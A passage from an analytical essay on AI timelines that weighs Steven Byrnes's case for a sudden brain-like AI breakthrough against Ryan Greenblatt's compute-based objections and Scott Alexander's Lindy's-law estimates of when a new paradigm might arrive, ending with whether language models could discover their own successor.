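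He argues that language models were useful long before they were general because copying human text gives quick results. A brain-like system would not have that shortcut, so it would look like a toy until it could understand things for itself. By that point, most of the difficult work would be over. Its developers could then make it larger and faster and run many copies. If they got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

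Byrnes concedes that a technology with huge profit potential rarely has a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions are the torpedo baseball bat, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The bat and the suitcase are weak support, since nobody had spent billions of dollars looking for them. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remained unproved despite a $1 million prize. It shows that people can fail to find an answer they badly want, but it gives no reason to expect that answer soon.

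In the comments on Byrnes's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to the jump from toy to superintelligence. He expects weaker versions of any new method to come first, probably combined with language models, and to run initially on very large computer clusters. He thinks someone with a big cluster would have used a cruder version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also argues that a simple core does not guarantee quick development, since modern language models took many years to develop even though he estimates that a 30-page guide could convey their essentials.

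Greenblatt also cites AlphaZero in arguing against Byrnes. He puts a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. If ten times as much computing adds g standard deviations of skill, closing the gap of 5.5 takes 10^(5.5/g) times as much computing.

| Gain from ten times the computing | Extra computing from skilled to strongly superhuman |
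|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt estimates a gain of 2 to 4 for AlphaZero, which he converts to roughly 30 to 300 times the computing. He expects a gain of about 1.2 for future AI at the level of top humans. If skilled human performance took Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² operations, and that rate held from there to superintelligence, superintelligence would take about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 40 times as many as GPT-4's training. A big AI company could afford that, but someone with a few chips could not. Reaching superintelligence might still not take long, because the data centers built for language models would already exist.

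Another commenter gives an evolutionary reason to expect weaker versions first. Evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's method should consist of many innovations that each help on their own. If there were 20, an AI with half of them might be a slow or expensive AGI. A third commenter replies that engineers who copy a finished design can't count on this. The modern steam engine also developed step by step, but someone who copies one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answers that brain-like AI may well be worse before it is better, but that the worse versions will impress nobody because language models will already do more.

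They also disagree about whether a brain-like system could use imitation to get an early start. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, whereas a system that imitates would just start repeating it. Greenblatt replies that the brain's method need not be able to use human text as it stands, as long as engineers can find some way to benefit from that text. The record favors Greenblatt, since AlphaGo and the learned weather models started from existing data.

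Byrnes then compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played quite well, within the human range. He compares the new method to AlphaGo and its successors, and admits that the analogy is imperfect. Greenblatt answers that the analogy implies language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and a new method would then pass the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. He considers this very different from a breakthrough in a basement.

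The analogy supports Byrnes on which approach gets there first, since the older Go programs never beat a champion. But AlphaGo kept their search method, and it came from a well-funded company working on a problem that other researchers were watching closely. It is a better precedent for a hybrid overtaking language models late than for an unknown rival doing so.

### Alexander's 25 percent

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026), a writer on science and AI, responds to people who say that AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He grants the need and asks how long a new paradigm might take. The transformer is nine years old, and he dates modern deep learning to sixteen years ago. He estimates a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

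He gets these numbers from *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time should be expected to last about as long again. Suppose the last breakthrough came a years ago and today is equally likely to fall anywhere between it and the next one. The wait will exceed t years only if the full gap is longer than a + t, which means that less than a/(a + t) of it has passed so far. Every fraction is equally likely, so

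P(wait longer than t) = a / (a + t)

Setting this to 75% gives t = a/3, or 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 years for deep learning. Setting it to 50% gives t = a, which matches his main estimates of 9 years for the transformer and 16 years for deep learning.

The result depends heavily on which past advance the next one should resemble. Alexander expects AGI to use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable approximation of how the brain learns. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, and Flapping Airplanes is considering replacing *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains all these networks. A change that fundamental may more closely resemble an older item on Alexander's list, the multi-layer perceptron of 1967.

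| Chance of a comparable advance within | Like the transformer (9 years ago) | Like deep learning (16 years ago) | Like the multi-layer perceptron (59 years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% | 5% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% | 14% |
| 25 years | 74% | 61% | 30% |

The assumption that today is a random moment is also doubtful. Applied in 2011, a year after Alexander's date for deep learning, the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within four months and an even chance within a year. Right after any breakthrough, it predicts another almost immediately. Its only input is a date that someone has to choose, so it doesn't account for what researchers are working on or how hard the problem is.

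A new paradigm might not lead to AGI. The formula estimates when some advance of a given size will come, but that advance might improve video generation or robotics without removing the obstacle to AGI. If half of all such advances would remove the obstacle, a 25% chance of the next one coming within three years means a 12.5% chance that it comes in that time and removes the obstacle.

Alexander considers his figures cautious because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI may soon help them. This argument is weaker if the new researchers aren't looking for alternatives, and McCaleb complains that most of them work on transformers. One of Byrnes's commenters gives a lower estimate, about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if current progress stalls. The commenter reasons that experiments using as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime have recently become affordable.

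Byrnes says the next paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away, and he is skeptical of anything under five. Counting from 2025, that means 2030 to 2050. Alexander's formula with the deep-learning date gives only a 40% chance that it arrives in this period, with 20% before and 40% after. The formula is too crude to refute Byrnes, but his "probably" implies a higher chance than 40%. His timing also matters for the head-start argument, because if language models reach AGI before 2030, they will almost certainly beat the method he is waiting for.

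Alexander also predicts that AI companies won't need a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects them to try existing proposals until one succeeds, and progress to continue from the same point at the same rate. The record gives some support to the prediction that companies will switch, since Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network soon after one had beaten their program. But the prediction that progress will continue at the same rate doesn't fit computer vision, where errors fell about four times as fast after the switch. It also depends on the new paradigm running well on the chips that companies already own, which Hooker's examples give reason to doubt.

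### Could language models find their own successor?

Some supporters of language models accept that AGI may need a different method but expect language models to discover it. In that case the head start would carry over, because the companies with the best language models would find the new method first.

Byrnes answers that he expects language models to help researchers, but only in the way that software libraries and search engines already do. He adds that even if language models did make the discovery, he isn't sure he would care, because he is mainly concerned with what happens after it.

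The first answer looks weaker than it did in 2025, because language models may now lead some research, which software libraries don't do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

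Independent evidence is less favorable to the models. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but inventing a new learning method is closer to the part the agents got wrong than to the engineering.

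The second answer makes sense for someone worried about the dangers of superintelligence, but it does not address which approach reaches AGI first. As one commenter points out, a language model that could invent a better paradigm by itself would presumably have to surpass human researchers first. It might still lack some human abilities, so it would not necessarily be AGI, but it would be close enough that the brain-like method would hardly count as having overtaken language models.

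If language models only make human researchers faster, the effect on the race is harder to judge. Brain-like AI would arrive sooner, but so would better language models, whose developers have the most computing power and the earliest access to new versions. Faster research can bring language models to their ceiling sooner without raising it. A brain-like entrant would benefit most if that ceiling were below AGI, because language models could not then reach AGI first and the entrant would need less time to get there.
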